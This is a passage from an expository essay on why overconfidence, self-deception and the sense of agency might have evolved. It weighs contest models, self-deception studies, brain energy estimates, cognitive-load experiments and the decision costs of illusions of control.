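| Stronger by 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stronger by 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Weaker by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weaker by 1.5 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Average, if all four are equally common | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Overconfidence gains *r*/2 − *c*/4 in the second row and loses *c*/2 in the fourth. These are equal when *r* is 1.5 times *c*, so the overconfident individual does better above that ratio. Johnson and colleagues give the same threshold for the simple version of the model, above which only overconfidence is stable.

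When the errors follow a bell curve instead, the threshold falls to about 0.7. At that ratio, a fight harms even the winner more than the resource is worth, so all the benefit of overconfidence comes from claiming resources that rivals leave unclaimed. Below the thresholds, a population may settle into a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, and if fights do enough damage, underconfidence is best. Unbiased individuals prevail only in a limited range of conditions.

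Even when overconfidence helps, more of it isn't always better. In the example, an individual with *k* = 2 in a population where everyone else has *k* = 1 would only get into more fights that it loses. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) observe in *Evolution*, a commentary published alongside the model, that healthy people's estimates of their abilities seem to start "just a little above where they really are", which fits a modest bias.

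The benefit is also purely competitive. If everyone in the example has *k* = 1, the average gain is 0.50, compared with 0.75 if everyone is unbiased, because overconfident individuals fight more. An unbiased individual in that overconfident population would gain even less, 0.44. Selection can therefore spread a bias that leaves the whole population worse off than accurate self-knowledge would.

### An inflated self-view or a bolder rule?

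The rule for claiming can be rearranged as *a* > *ν* − *k*, so *k* need not be a mistake about oneself. An individual who overrates their own strength by 1 unit, and fights anyone who seems weaker, behaves exactly like one who knows their own strength and fights anyone who seems less than 1 unit stronger. Underrating every rival by 1 unit would have the same effect. Van Veelen and Nowak point out that evolution could have produced the winning strategy through overconfidence or through a rational policy without it, and they leave open which describes people better. The same problem arose for error management theory in the case of the film star, whose boldness required no false belief.

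Johnson and colleagues argue that an overconfident individual can behave as well as a rational one with much less information, whereas the rational one would need full information and would have to add a particular "risk premium" to every decision. They also think, as Johnson had argued earlier, that the bias may have required fewer biological resources, in which case selection could favour it even though both approaches lead to the same fights.

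But this saving is assumed rather than measured, because the model's fitness equation includes the value of the resource and the damage from fighting but not the energy or time that either kind of brain uses. It isn't obvious that the bolder rule would use more. A brain that overrates itself by 1 has to store that number, and so does a brain that is willing to challenge rivals who seem as much as 1 unit stronger. Working out the best number for every new contest would take much more effort, but an inherited bias doesn't do that either.

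A fixed bias also suits only some contests, because the best *k* depends on *r*/*c*, which changes. Small birds, for example, take more risks to find food towards the end of the day, when they need enough energy to survive the night. Johnson and colleagues accept that the best bias varies with hunger, age, strength and status. A brain that adjusted its self-image to all of these would do some of the calculation the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

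In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) argue that explanations of this type are still "lacking in crucial regards". Like McKay and Efferson, they distinguish biased beliefs (cognitive biases) from biased behaviour (outcome biases). An outcome bias is a failure to behave in the best way, but a cognitive bias may be part of the best available way of behaving. Evidence on cognitive biases is hard to collect because only the individual experiences them.

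Castellano (2014), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, traces the disagreement to the decision rule. Johnson and Fowler take the rule "claim if you think you are stronger" as given and let selection adjust only the bias. Marshall and colleagues want the evolutionary model to derive the rule too. This matters because if boldness is advantageous and only self-image can change, overconfidence is bound to evolve. If selection could also change the rule, the model might instead produce individuals who judge their own strength accurately but are willing to take on slightly stronger rivals.

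Castellano applies the second approach to a female's choice of mate. The ideal calculation uses the full range of male quality in the population and the chance of every possible misjudgement. When her assessments are unreliable, a female can come close to this by noting how far a male seems to be above or below average, and giving that difference less weight the less accurate her assessments are. If a similar approximation works for contests, the alternative to overconfidence may not be very demanding. Writing about optimism, Anneli Jefferson finds conceptual problems in matching this kind of theory to the data, as well as evidence against it.

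Van Veelen and Nowak also mention a way overconfidence could evolve without a contest. People who think they are good at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be people who played often. Suppose cautious people always end up with 10 units of food, while gamblers have a one in four chance of 30 and otherwise get nothing. The gamblers average only 7.5, but if food is so scarce that only people with more than 20 units can raise children, every parent of the next generation will be a gambler. This explains overconfidence only where selection favours extreme success, and a taste for risk would have the same effect without overconfidence.

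### Convincing the rival

In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals' opinions of themselves have no effect on what their rivals see, but Robert Trivers's hypothesis that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others depends on such an effect. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers thinks that a solitary animal would gain little or nothing by misrepresenting reality to itself. An animal living among others of its kind might benefit. The stress of lying can show in people's eye movements, voices or sweating palms, but people who believe what they are saying don't feel that stress. Trivers suggests that the mind keeps the truth in its unconscious part and the falsehood in its conscious part, which other people see first. The idea could apply to other animals too, since an animal assessing an opponent before a fight has reason to notice how highly the opponent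 seems to rate itself.

In the earlier example, an individual who was weaker by 1.5 lost 0.50 on average from being overconfident, because the unbiased rival never yielded. If the individual's confidence is fully convincing, the rival also overrates them by 1. The rival's lead of 1.5 then looks like 0.5, so the rival yields half the time and the overconfident individual gains 0.25 on average. A bold but accurate individual would get this benefit only if they could also look stronger than they were.

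A deliberate bluff could make people look stronger. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that believing one's own exaggeration is better because it removes the signs of lying, saves the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and may reduce retaliation if others discover the truth. The claim about effort is more specific than any in the contest model about the effort of maintaining a belief, because it compares the false belief with lying, which is known to occupy attention.

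Trivers also lists disadvantages of self-deception, including a poor grasp of reality, especially social reality, and an inefficient, fragmented mind. He gives the example of his own habit of pocketing other people's pens, matches and lighters without noticing. He suggests that being unaware of the habit helps him deny any bad intention, but he also pockets the chalk he is using during lectures and has nothing left to write with.

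In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) asked 73 first-year students at two London universities to predict the marks that they and the others in their tutorial group would get for their next assignment, and how everyone would rank. The students made their predictions after their first tutorial, when almost none of them had known each other for more than three weeks, and earned £1 for each exact prediction. Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as the mark a student predicted for themselves minus their actual mark, and deception of others as the median mark their peers predicted for them minus the same actual mark.

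Both measures subtract the same mark, so they would tend to rise and fall together even if the predictions were unrelated. Lamba and Nityananda therefore held the actual result constant. With this control, the correlation was 0.31 for marks and 0.42 for ranks, and it was no weaker about six weeks later (0.40 and 0.47). Overconfident students got more credit than they had earned, and underconfident ones got less. Self-deception also had a drawback in the first week, when students who overestimated their own marks tended to overestimate other people's, but this link had gone by the sixth week.

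With the actual mark held constant, though, the result means only that students who rated themselves highly were also rated highly by their peers. Confident students may have persuaded the others, or the students and their peers may both have noticed a real ability that one assignment didn't measure. The second explanation is plausible because in the first week neither kind of prediction correlated with the marks. This objection is weaker for the students' ranks, since predictions of rank did match the results somewhat (0.39 for both). The study also didn't test whether overconfident students unconsciously knew the truth, as Trivers's hypothesis requires, so they may simply have been wrong.

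Later research gives the social route partial support. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports a study in which teenage boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier questions whether "self-deception" is the right term for such biases and thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run. In McKay and his colleagues' experiment, people chose self-deceivers less often as partners, so looking impressive may help more with rivals than with partners. Van Leeuwen's *Spandrels of Self-Deception* rejects the adaptive explanation and treats self-deception as a by-product of other features of the mind.

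If people can bluff without believing the bluff, selection may favour bluffing over overconfidence. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* by simulating an extended version of Johnson and Fowler's contest. Each player had a fixed real ability, a number for how much they overrated it, and another for how much they exaggerated it to others. Players claimed a resource if they rated themselves above the ability their neighbour displayed, and they copied the habits of more successful players.

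Without punishment, the players who bluffed least disappeared first. Overconfidence rose only later, when nearly everyone was bluffing, and the population ended up with high levels of both. Li and colleagues then added a penalty that could reset players' bluffing and overconfidence to the lowest levels in the population after a fight exposed their real ability. This greatly reduced overconfidence, but bluffing stayed higher. Li and colleagues think bluffing is more robust because it benefits the bluffer immediately by making rivals back down, whereas overconfidence only makes a player claim more often. The strongest players developed the most of both because they won most of the fights that their bluffing failed to prevent.

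Players in the simulation could not be underconfident, because the lowest permitted level of overconfidence was zero, so the average had to be above zero unless every player was perfectly accurate. The simulation also let players bluff perfectly well without believing the bluff, which Trivers says real people find difficult. It shows how selection might act if he is wrong, but it cannot test whether he is.

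### Contests over credit

In Johnson and Fowler's model, players judge their strength against a rival's. They don't judge whether they caused their own movements, and a simple deterministic machine could follow the rule for claiming a resource. So a population could evolve to overrate its strength while its members had a perfectly accurate feeling of agency and no beliefs about free will.

The model doesn't directly explain illusions of control over dice or lift doors either, because overconfident individuals in it benefit largely from rivals sometimes backing down. It fits better where control depends on other people, as with influence over a group.

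The same reasoning might also apply to judgements of agency when people compete for credit. Suppose two hunters shoot at the same deer and neither can tell whose arrow killed it. If they both say "I did it", they quarrel, and if only one does, he gets the larger share of meat. A hunter who leans towards "I did it" will sometimes be wrong but will less often give up a kill that was his. As in the contest, he could make the same claim without believing it, so evolution would favour the false belief only if it had some further advantage, such as making him more convincing.

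Trivers describes biases of this kind, such as remembering successes selectively and switching from the active voice for good results to the passive for bad ones, so that "I won the contract" becomes "the contract was lost". He also thinks that people's conscious accounts of their intentions may partly be rationalisations, ready in case someone challenges them. He supports this with evidence that brain activity begins about 350 milliseconds before a person is aware of intending to act, which he takes to show that the conscious mind is more "an on-looker than a decision-maker". This evidence is disputed, but his point about rationalisation doesn't depend on it. A man who takes a colleague's pen and then invents an innocent reason correctly believes that he took it but is wrong about why.

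## What does a sense of agency cost in energy and attention?

A sense of agency can do harm through error, as when overconfidence makes someone lose a fight, but it would use energy and attention even if it never misled anyone. Some people think this alone makes the feeling of control a puzzle. A reader of AskPhilosophers (2005), a website where philosophers answer the public, argued that if nobody can choose independently of the laws of nature, it would have been "more efficient" for evolution to produce automata without the feeling. Another reader argued on AskPhilosophers (2006) that philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as people do but experience nothing, would be simpler and so more likely to evolve.

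The philosopher Peter Lipton answered both. He agreed that a zombie could probably do everything people do, and just as efficiently, but argued that evolution could still produce creatures that do these things with the help of consciousness. And if consciousness doesn't help, it could be a by-product of how we do things, like the "lub-dub" of a beating heart. That sound comes from the closing of valves that keep blood moving in the right direction, so the heart has no separate noise-making part that evolution could remove to save energy.

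The efficiency argument depends on the feeling of control being more like an optional addition to the processes that control action than an inseparable part of them. But an automaton without this feeling that shook branches for fruit would still have to predict where its arm would go, correct the movement, and distinguish branches it had shaken from those the wind had shaken. It would save only the additional resources the feeling requires. We therefore need separate estimates of the resources needed to build a brain, to run it, and to add one more representation to a brain that is already running.

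### What an idle brain uses

A human brain takes a lot of energy to build and maintain. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report that it makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. The share is much higher in childhood, when the brain is forming and reshaping its connections. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, put the peak at almost 45 per cent, around the age of five.

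Focusing on a task adds surprisingly little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thought raises it by only about 5 per cent. Activity increases in the regions used for the task but falls in the default mode network, a set of regions that is more active when the mind wanders. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that individual regions may use up to 50 per cent more energy during a task, but studies of the whole brain have found increases ranging from none to about 10 per cent. They estimate that the typical increase is no more than 5 per cent of the brain's energy use, or 1 per cent of the whole body's.

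Whole-body measurements are consistent with this. Sitting and reading uses about as much energy as just sitting. Chess players in a laboratory match used no more energy than when they sat and rested, despite the popular story that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments.

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka conclude that idling saves little energy. Someone who sits in front of a crossword without trying to solve it will daydream instead, and most of their neurons will keep firing. Some of this background firing may protect the cells by keeping toxic molecules from building up. When researchers kept mice short of food, neurons in the visual cortex fired as often as before but saved energy by regulating their resting voltage less strictly. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka therefore suspect that selection has acted more strongly on how brains are built than on how eagerly animals use them.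 The energy use of a sense of agency would be hard to explain if it had required a large new brain region, but much easier if it relies on predictions that the brain already needs for movement.

### A teaspoon of sugar a day

Jamadar and colleagues put the brain's power at about 17 watts. Five per cent of that, kept up for a whole day, is

0.05 × 17 W × 86,400 s ≈ 73,000 J ≈ 18 kilocalories

If the brain's power use is rounded up to 20 watts, concentration on every kind of task would use 1 watt, or about 21 kilocalories over 24 hours. That is roughly the energy in a teaspoon of sugar, and the sense of agency could account for only part of it.

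But this limit covers only the energy that concentration adds to rest. The feeling of agency also accompanies movements that need no concentration, and a resting person who daydreams about tomorrow may imagine acting in it. So some of the energy that the sense of agency uses is probably part of the resting brain's budget. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau give a looser limit in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, attributing about 20 per cent of the brain's energy to local activity that varies with mental demands. That is 3.4 watts, or 70 kilocalories a day, and it has to cover seeing, hearing, remembering and everything else that people do with their brains. If the sense of agency took a hundredth of it, it would use less than 1 kilocalorie a day.

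Forming an explicit belief, such as belief in free will, may take more energy than holding it. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that energy use is typically highest while someone learns a completely new skill, and can fall back to its resting level after training. In fruit flies, forming long-term memories can reduce survival when food or water is short, and starving flies stop forming them. But a child who never believed in free will would presumably learn some other way of thinking about choices, and that would take energy too.

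Predicting the effects of one's own actions may also save energy. A brain that predicts what it will sense can concentrate on whatever differs from the prediction instead of processing everything in full. In one study that Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka describe, parts of the brain used around 10 per cent more oxygen when people saw highly unpredictable images than when they saw predictable ones. People's brains also respond less to sounds they produce themselves than to the same kind of sound from elsewhere. However, the saving comes from the prediction, and an automaton could predict the sound of its own footsteps without feeling anything.

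### Why a tiny cost still counts

In a large population, natural selection could act on even such a small disadvantage. Traits become more or less common partly by luck, because some individuals happen to leave many descendants. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection outweighs luck when a trait changes fitness by more than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of individuals who breed. If *N* is 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005, or one part in 20,000.

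Suppose that the sense of agency uses 1 per cent of the energy that goal-directed thought adds. Its share of the body's resting energy is then

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001

Suppose also that losing one ten-thousandth of one's energy reduces fitness by one ten-thousandth. Nobody knows whether it does, and the answer would depend on how scarce food was. But on these assumptions the cost is twice the threshold, so selection would tend to remove a sense of agency that did nothing useful. In a population of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.0005, so luck would matter more than the cost.

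In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey says that the extra 5 per cent used during constant concentration adds up to a full day of the brain's energy over 20 days. He thinks this could have decided whether people survived when food was hard to find, and that they evolved to be "very stingy" with energy as a result.

The energy a sense of agency uses is small only relative to what it helps a person gain. One ten-thousandth of the body's resting energy is about 0.18 kilocalories a day, or 64 a year, which is less than an apple contains. A sense of agency that used this much would make up for it by helping someone find one extra apple a year. The same arithmetic weakens the suggestion that false beliefs evolved because they use less energy than accurate beliefs combined with caution, since even a small difference in how well people acted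 would matter more than the energy saved.

### Remembering digits while steering a dot

The attention a sense of agency takes up may matter more than the energy it uses. People can attend to only a few things at once, so even a sense of agency that used hardly any energy could interfere with other tasks. Psychologists study this by adding cognitive load, such as having people hold digits in memory while they do another task, and observing what gets worse.

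In a 2013 experiment by Nicholas Hon and colleagues, people pressed an arrow key, saw a dot move, and rated how much they had caused the movement. They gave lower ratings when they had more to remember. But *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2016) reports that ratings fell only when the dot moved in the expected direction within 100 milliseconds.

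Wen and colleagues had 18 students steer a dot that moved across a screen for ten seconds. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 20 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. While steering, the students had to remember either three digits or seven, and afterwards they rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9. When they could steer wherever they liked, remembering seven digits instead of three lowered their average rating from 5.87 to 5.49. When they had to steer the dot into a square, the number of digits did not affect their ratings.

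Wen and colleagues concluded that comparing each key press with the dot's response takes attention, but that people can judge their control from success without much attention. When the dot reached the square it turned red, so success was obvious. People remembered no fewer digits when there was a square, which suggests that the square didn't just make them concentrate harder on the dot. Ratings can't show whether remembering digits weakened the experience of control or only made people less sure how to report it. The effect of remembering digits was also small. Lengthening the delay from 100 to 700 milliseconds lowered ratings about seven times as much.

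The four studies in *Attentional Control and Inferences of Agency* (2015) may be compatible with this, though they seem to contradict it. People sometimes felt that they had caused an outcome because it matched a goal they had set, and sometimes because the experimenters had primed them with information about it. Load weakened the sense of agency that came from goals but not the kind that came from priming. A person who has to keep a goal in mind and check the outcome against it is already using working memory, and the digits compete for the same space. A visible square and a dot that turns red reduce how much a person has to remember and check.

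### Pulling on a resistance band

In *Physical and mental effort disrupts the implicit sense of agency*, Howard, Edwards and Bayliss measured the sense of agency through intentional binding rather than ratings. In intentional binding, an action and its result seem closer together in time. Participants pressed a key and heard a tone 0.5 to 1.5 seconds later, then held the key down for as long as the gap had seemed to last. In a comparison task, they did the same for the gap between two tones they had not caused.

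In the third experiment, participants also had to remember two or eight letters. They underestimated the gap by an average of 215 milliseconds when they had caused the tone, but by only 22 milliseconds when they had not. The effect of their own action was weaker when they had eight letters to remember. In the other two experiments, participants pulled on an exercise band that required about 5 or about 25 newtons of force. Pulling harder weakened binding when they pulled with the hand that wasn't pressing the key. When the same hand did both, pulling harder had no clear effect overall, though it did weaken binding in people who felt a big difference between the bands.

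These results are fragile. The crucial test in each experiment was whether effort changed people's judgements more when they had caused the tone than when they had not. The *p*-values were 0.154, 0.049 and 0.04, so one experiment missed the usual threshold of 0.05 and two only just passed it. Howard and colleagues recommend larger samples. In a very similar earlier experiment, Jelle Demanet and colleagues found the opposite, that pulling a stronger band increased binding. They measured binding with a clock face instead of asking people to reproduce the gap, but it isn't obvious why that would reverse the result. In a doctoral thesis, Howard also found that effort had a less reliable influence on brain responses to self-produced outcomes. Qu, Ma and Hommel (2021) found in *Cognitive load dissociates explicit and implicit measures of body ownership and agency* that load did not affect the explicit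 and implicit measures in the same way.

Howard and colleagues argue that effort weakens the sense of agency by using up mental resources it needs. If producing a sense of agency takes much attention, it should also impair a second task, such as remembering letters. Their third experiment provides some evidence against this, because people remembered letters about as accurately when they caused a tone themselves as when they only listened to it. With 34 people in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it did detect a fall in accuracy from 92 to 72 per cent when people had to remember eight letters instead of two.

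### Flattering comparisons under pressure

Cognitive load seems to affect the better-than-average effect differently. In *Social Threat and Cognitive Load Magnify Self-Enhancement and Attenuate Self-Deprecation*, Beer, Chester and Hughes (2013) photographed students and later showed them what strangers supposedly thought of the pictures. In the first experiment, 62 students compared themselves with an average student on undesirable traits, using a scale from −2 (much less than average) to +2 (much more). They averaged −0.51 after being told that every stranger had found them likable, and −0.64 after being told that most had not. The lower score means that the threat to their self-esteem made their comparisons more flattering.

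The second experiment, with 136 students, added mental load by having some remember a five-digit number and others a single digit. The students also compared their chances of good events with those of other students. Some of these events were common, such as spending no night in hospital for five years, and some were rare, such as spending none for fifty years.

| Average comparison with peers | Neither | Load only | Threat only | Both |
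|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable traits | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| Common good events | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Rare good events | −0.73 | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Both load and threat made students more favourable to themselves in every row. The last row is the most informative because it covers rare good events, which people usually think are less likely to happen to them than to others. Load made students less pessimistic about these events. Many psychologists attribute the pessimism to mental shortcuts, such as thinking about oneself and forgetting that the event is rare for everyone. If shortcuts were the whole explanation, load should have increased the pessimism by making people rely on them more. Beer and colleagues conclude that the wish to see oneself favourably has a strong influence when attention is short.

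The evidence isn't decisive. The effects of load were modest (*p*-values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04) and came from one group of students. Earlier studies had found that load sometimes made comparisons more flattering and sometimes made no difference, and in a 1999 study people under load tended, if anything, to rate their skills even less favourably. The students who received no threat had just heard that everyone liked their photograph, so they weren't a neutral comparison group.

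### What strain can reveal

A judgement that weakens under cognitive load needs attention. If a bias grows under load instead, it seems to be a default that takes effort to correct. By this reasoning, feeling in control takes effort and so does being modest about oneself, so a flattering self-view would use less attention than an accurate one.

For agency, this conclusion is too quick, because load may simply make people worse at telling what they caused from what they didn't. If so, their estimates should move towards the control they generally expect, as they did for the person testing 1,000 buttons. Suppose that strain lowers the weight they give to the evidence from 0.9 to 0.7:

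| Expected control (*μ*) | Weight (*w*) | Estimate when true control is 100 | Estimate when true control is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 95 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 85 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 99 | 9 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 97 | 27 |

In every case, strain makes people feel less in control when they have control and more in control when they don't. An experiment that tests only people who have control will find that strain "weakens the sense of agency", even if it actually makes people worse at telling the two situations apart. In Wen and colleagues' task, the dot always responded to participants' commands, if late, so the task could not have shown that strain makes people without control feel more in control.

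Hon and Poh (2016), in *Sleep deprivation produces feelings of vicarious agency*, tested the effect of lost sleep rather than load. Thirty-six people did a dot task once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. The dot moved the way they had pressed on half the trials and the opposite way on the other half. Lost sleep did not affect how responsible they felt when the dot moved the way they had pressed. When it moved the opposite way, they rated their responsibility about 26 per cent higher after the sleepless night than when they were rested.

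Hon and Poh had excluded ratings on the wrong side of the scale, so the tired participants didn't think they had controlled these movements. They were only less sure that they hadn't. Hon and Poh suggest that tiredness weakens the brain's response to a mismatch between its prediction and what happened. The result also resembles the bottom two rows of the table, where a person who expects to be in control changes little when they are right and a lot when they are wrong. If this is right, feeling in control is the default, and tiredness makes people worse at noticing a lack of control. This fits less well with the finding that load lowers ratings when people are in control, but losing sleep and remembering a string of digits may not disrupt the same process.

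### Why mental effort feels costly

It is odd that people dislike thinking so much if it uses so little extra energy. A July 2026 review by Otto and colleagues describes a task in which people watch a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter one, two or more places back. People will give up money, and even accept physical pain, to avoid the hardest versions. A popular explanation was that self-control uses up the brain's glucose, so a sugary drink should restore self-control. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that other researchers could not replicate the benefit of glucose.

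Otto and colleagues compare three other explanations and find no consensus among researchers. They would have different implications for the sense of agency.

One view is that many tasks use the same mental systems, so doing one means giving up the chance to do another. The cost of a sense of agency would then depend on whether it occupies systems that other tasks need. A feeling that automatically accompanies every movement would hardly interfere with other tasks, while stopping to work out who broke a vase would interfere more.

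Another account measures effort by how much people have to change their beliefs. If *p* is the probability of each possibility before the evidence and *q* the probability afterwards, the size of the change, in bits, is

*D* = Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

Suppose someone reaching for a light switch is 95 per cent sure that they will be the one who turns on the light. If it comes on as expected and they become 99 per cent sure that they did it, *D* is about 0.04 bits. If they find that someone else pressed another switch and their confidence drops to 1 per cent, *D* is about 4.2 bits. The second change is more than a hundred times as large. The usual sense of agency would therefore take very little energy or attention to maintain, because most of the time the outcome only confirms what the person expected.

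In the third explanation, the brain is a network that moves more easily into some patterns of activity than others, and mental work feels hard when it requires patterns that are unstable or difficult to reach. Familiar actions presumably use easy patterns, but nobody has worked out how the sense of agency fits in.

Felt effort can also differ from energy use. People who are absorbed in a demanding task often find it almost effortless. Otto and colleagues cite evidence that this absorption is stronger when people's actions are closely linked to outcomes, possibly because it makes them feel in control. If that is right, a sense of agency could make hard work more bearable without changing how many calories it burns.

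### Agency and fatigue

Pizzolla, Marotta and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, discuss the idea that effort can strengthen or weaken the sense of agency depending on whether people expect it. A climber who plans for a hard ascent may take the strain as a sign that they are carrying out their plan, whereas unexpected strain creates a mismatch between prediction and experience. The idea is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for the experiments with exercise bands. Howard and colleagues told participants before each block which band to hold, so the effort was predictable, but binding still weakened.

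Pizzolla and colleagues propose that agency and fatigue both come from the system that predicts the body's needs and regulates its energy. When its predictions fail, they suggest, people feel less in control and their actions feel heavier. They cite disorders in which both problems are common. In functional movement disorders, for example, patients make movements that look voluntary but feel involuntary, and more than 75 per cent have severe fatigue. Yet no study has tested whether the patients with the worst fatigue also have the most disturbed sense of agency, so the two could have separate causes.

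If the proposal is correct, the feeling of control is a sign that the body's predictions are working well, and losing it would make life more tiring. The reader on AskPhilosophers suggested almost the opposite, that we would run more efficiently without it. But feeling tired doesn't measure energy use, and none of these studies measured how much energy the sense of agency itself requires.

A direct test might compare the brain's glucose use while people made the same movements with and without a feeling of control over the result, but even that could mislead. Hon and Poh cite brain scans in which frontal and parietal areas became more active as people felt less in control. If glucose use rose when the feeling disappeared, the extra energy might be going into detecting that something was wrong, and the sense of agency would appear to save energy.

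## What do mistaken beliefs about agency cost in decisions?

A sense of agency can lead people to make bad choices even if it takes little energy and attention. The harm can range from nothing to the loss of someone's life savings, depending on whether the mistaken belief changes what the person does and how much worse their choice is than the best option.

### Errors that change no choice

Suppose the woman in the lift mistakenly believes that nothing settled beforehand whether she would press the button. If she learned the truth, she would still be late, still have the same reasons to press, and still press. The mistake therefore does not make her decision any worse. The belief would be completely harmless only if the same were true of every other decision she makes.

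Mistakenly believing that determinism is false may have little effect on most decisions. Someone choosing between two jobs needs to know about the pay, the work and the people. Learning that the past had already determined their choice wouldn't tell them which job they would choose, so they would still have to compare the two. The most likely exceptions are decisions in which people treat the causes of behaviour as relevant, such as how harshly to punish a thief.

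People act much more directly on beliefs about whether they control an outcome. A passenger presses a non-working "close door" button only because they think it works.

### Why small mistakes do little harm

Many decisions are about how much to do. Suppose a farmer is deciding how long to spend weeding her beans. Weeding for *x* hours adds 12*x* − *x*² kilograms to the crop, and each hour is worth 2 kilograms to her if she spends it on something else. Her net gain is

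*V*(*x*) = 12*x* − *x*² − 2*x* = 10*x* − *x*²

The best choice is 5 hours, which gains 25 kilograms. If she overestimates her influence on the crop and thinks weeding adds 14*x* − *x*², she will weed for 6 hours and gain 24 kilograms. She works 20 per cent too long but loses only 4 per cent of the gain.

She loses so little because the curve is almost flat near its peak. If *x*\* is the best choice and a bias moves the actual choice by *b*, then

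*V*(*x*\* + *b*) ≈ *V*(*x*\*) + *V*′(*x*\*)*b* + ½*V*″(*x*\*)*b*²

The slope *V*′ is zero at the peak, so the middle term disappears and the loss is about ½*kb*². The curvature, *k* = −*V*″(*x*\*), measures how sharply the curve bends at the peak. In this example *k* is 2, so the loss is *b*². Halving the bias to half an hour would cut the loss to a quarter of a kilogram.

In their 1985 theory, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behaviour near-rational if people would gain very little by switching to the best choice. For example, a firm that is slow to adjust its prices when demand changes may lose very little profit.

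Correcting a small mistake can do more harm than the mistake. To find out how much weeding helps, the farmer would have to weed some rows for longer than others and compare the harvests. If that took an extra hour, she would give up 2 kilograms to save 1.

Yes-or-no decisions follow a similar pattern. For the animal that shook branches for fruit, trying was worthwhile when the chance of success was above about 9 per cent. If the animal overestimates every chance by 2 percentage points, it will wrongly shake only the branches with a chance between about 7 and 9 per cent. Shaking even the worst of these loses just 0.22 units on average, because its chance of success is only slightly below the level that makes trying worthwhile.

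Overestimating control may also be easier to correct than underestimating it. Yon and colleagues cite models of learning in which agents that are pessimistic about their control miss available rewards, while agents with grandiose beliefs about it do not suffer. This is probably because people who never try get no evidence that they were wrong, while those who try too often do.

### Where the argument fails

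Large biases are very harmful under the same formula. If the farmer thought weeding added 20*x* − *x*², she would weed for 9 hours and lose 16 of the 25 kilograms. A bias also does more harm when something else has already pushed the choice too far in the same direction. If she already weeded for 2 hours too long out of habit, an extra hour caused by bias would increase her loss from 4 kilograms to 9.

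Weeding for an hour too long each season would lose her 10 kilograms over ten seasons, while a single test of the rows would still use up only 2.

The argument also requires the payoff curve to be smooth. A hiker who thinks he can jump 10 centimetres farther than he really can will still clear a narrow ditch, but he may die trying to jump a ravine that is 5 centimetres too wide for him.

Gambling on a machine has no flat region, because the average loss is proportional to the amount bet. If a slot machine keeps 5 per cent of the money people bet, each pound bet loses 5 pence on average, so the best amount to bet is nothing, leaving aside any enjoyment. Our ancestors often faced tasks in which effort helped up to a point, but they had no machines designed to take a little from every attempt, hundreds of times an hour.

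### Traders and the moving line

Financial traders bet repeatedly in noisy markets, where it is hard to tell skill from luck. In *Trading on illusions* (2003), Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues measured the illusion of control in 107 traders from four organisations. According to Daily Speculations, a website about markets, the traders watched a line on a graph move up or down every half-second for 50 seconds, and the researchers told them that pressing Z, X or C might affect it. The keys had no effect. Some traders realised this, but others were convinced that they had full control.

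The traders with stronger illusions received lower performance ratings from their managers and earned less. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues concluded that the illusion is maladaptive, at least in this setting. This is the most direct evidence of harm in a real job, but it is a correlation. Because the keys never worked, a trader who was bad at telling a pattern from noise would also have appeared to have a strong illusion, and might have traded badly for the same reason.

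The harm could also be larger than the study suggests, since anyone who had already lost their job because of their illusions could not have taken part. But some researchers think some overconfidence helps traders keep going through inevitable losses. Lower pay in finance is also a poor guide to how the same illusion affected reproduction in the distant past.

None of this depends on belief in free will. A trader could be certain that the past had determined every keystroke and still wrongly think that pressing Z had moved the line.

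### Paying to keep a choice

People will also give up money to make a decision themselves. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), 50 people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block of trials, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In another, the right shape avoided a £10 loss. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time and choosing was worth £5 a trial in the first block.

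After 120 trials of this, participants could hand each choice to a computer program instead. They saw how often the program was right and what it charged. A program that was right 90 per cent of the time and charged £2, for example, was worth about £7.

Someone who only wanted money would have used the program on half the trials, but participants used it on 29 per cent. They chose for themselves almost half the time when the program was the better option, and handed the choice over only 5 per cent of the time when it was the worse one. These decisions lost them about 70 pence a trial.

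Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimated that when participants' own choice was worth £5, a program had to be worth £8.15 before they were as likely to use it as not. They were therefore giving up £3.15 to keep the choice. When trying to avoid losses, they gave up £4.18.

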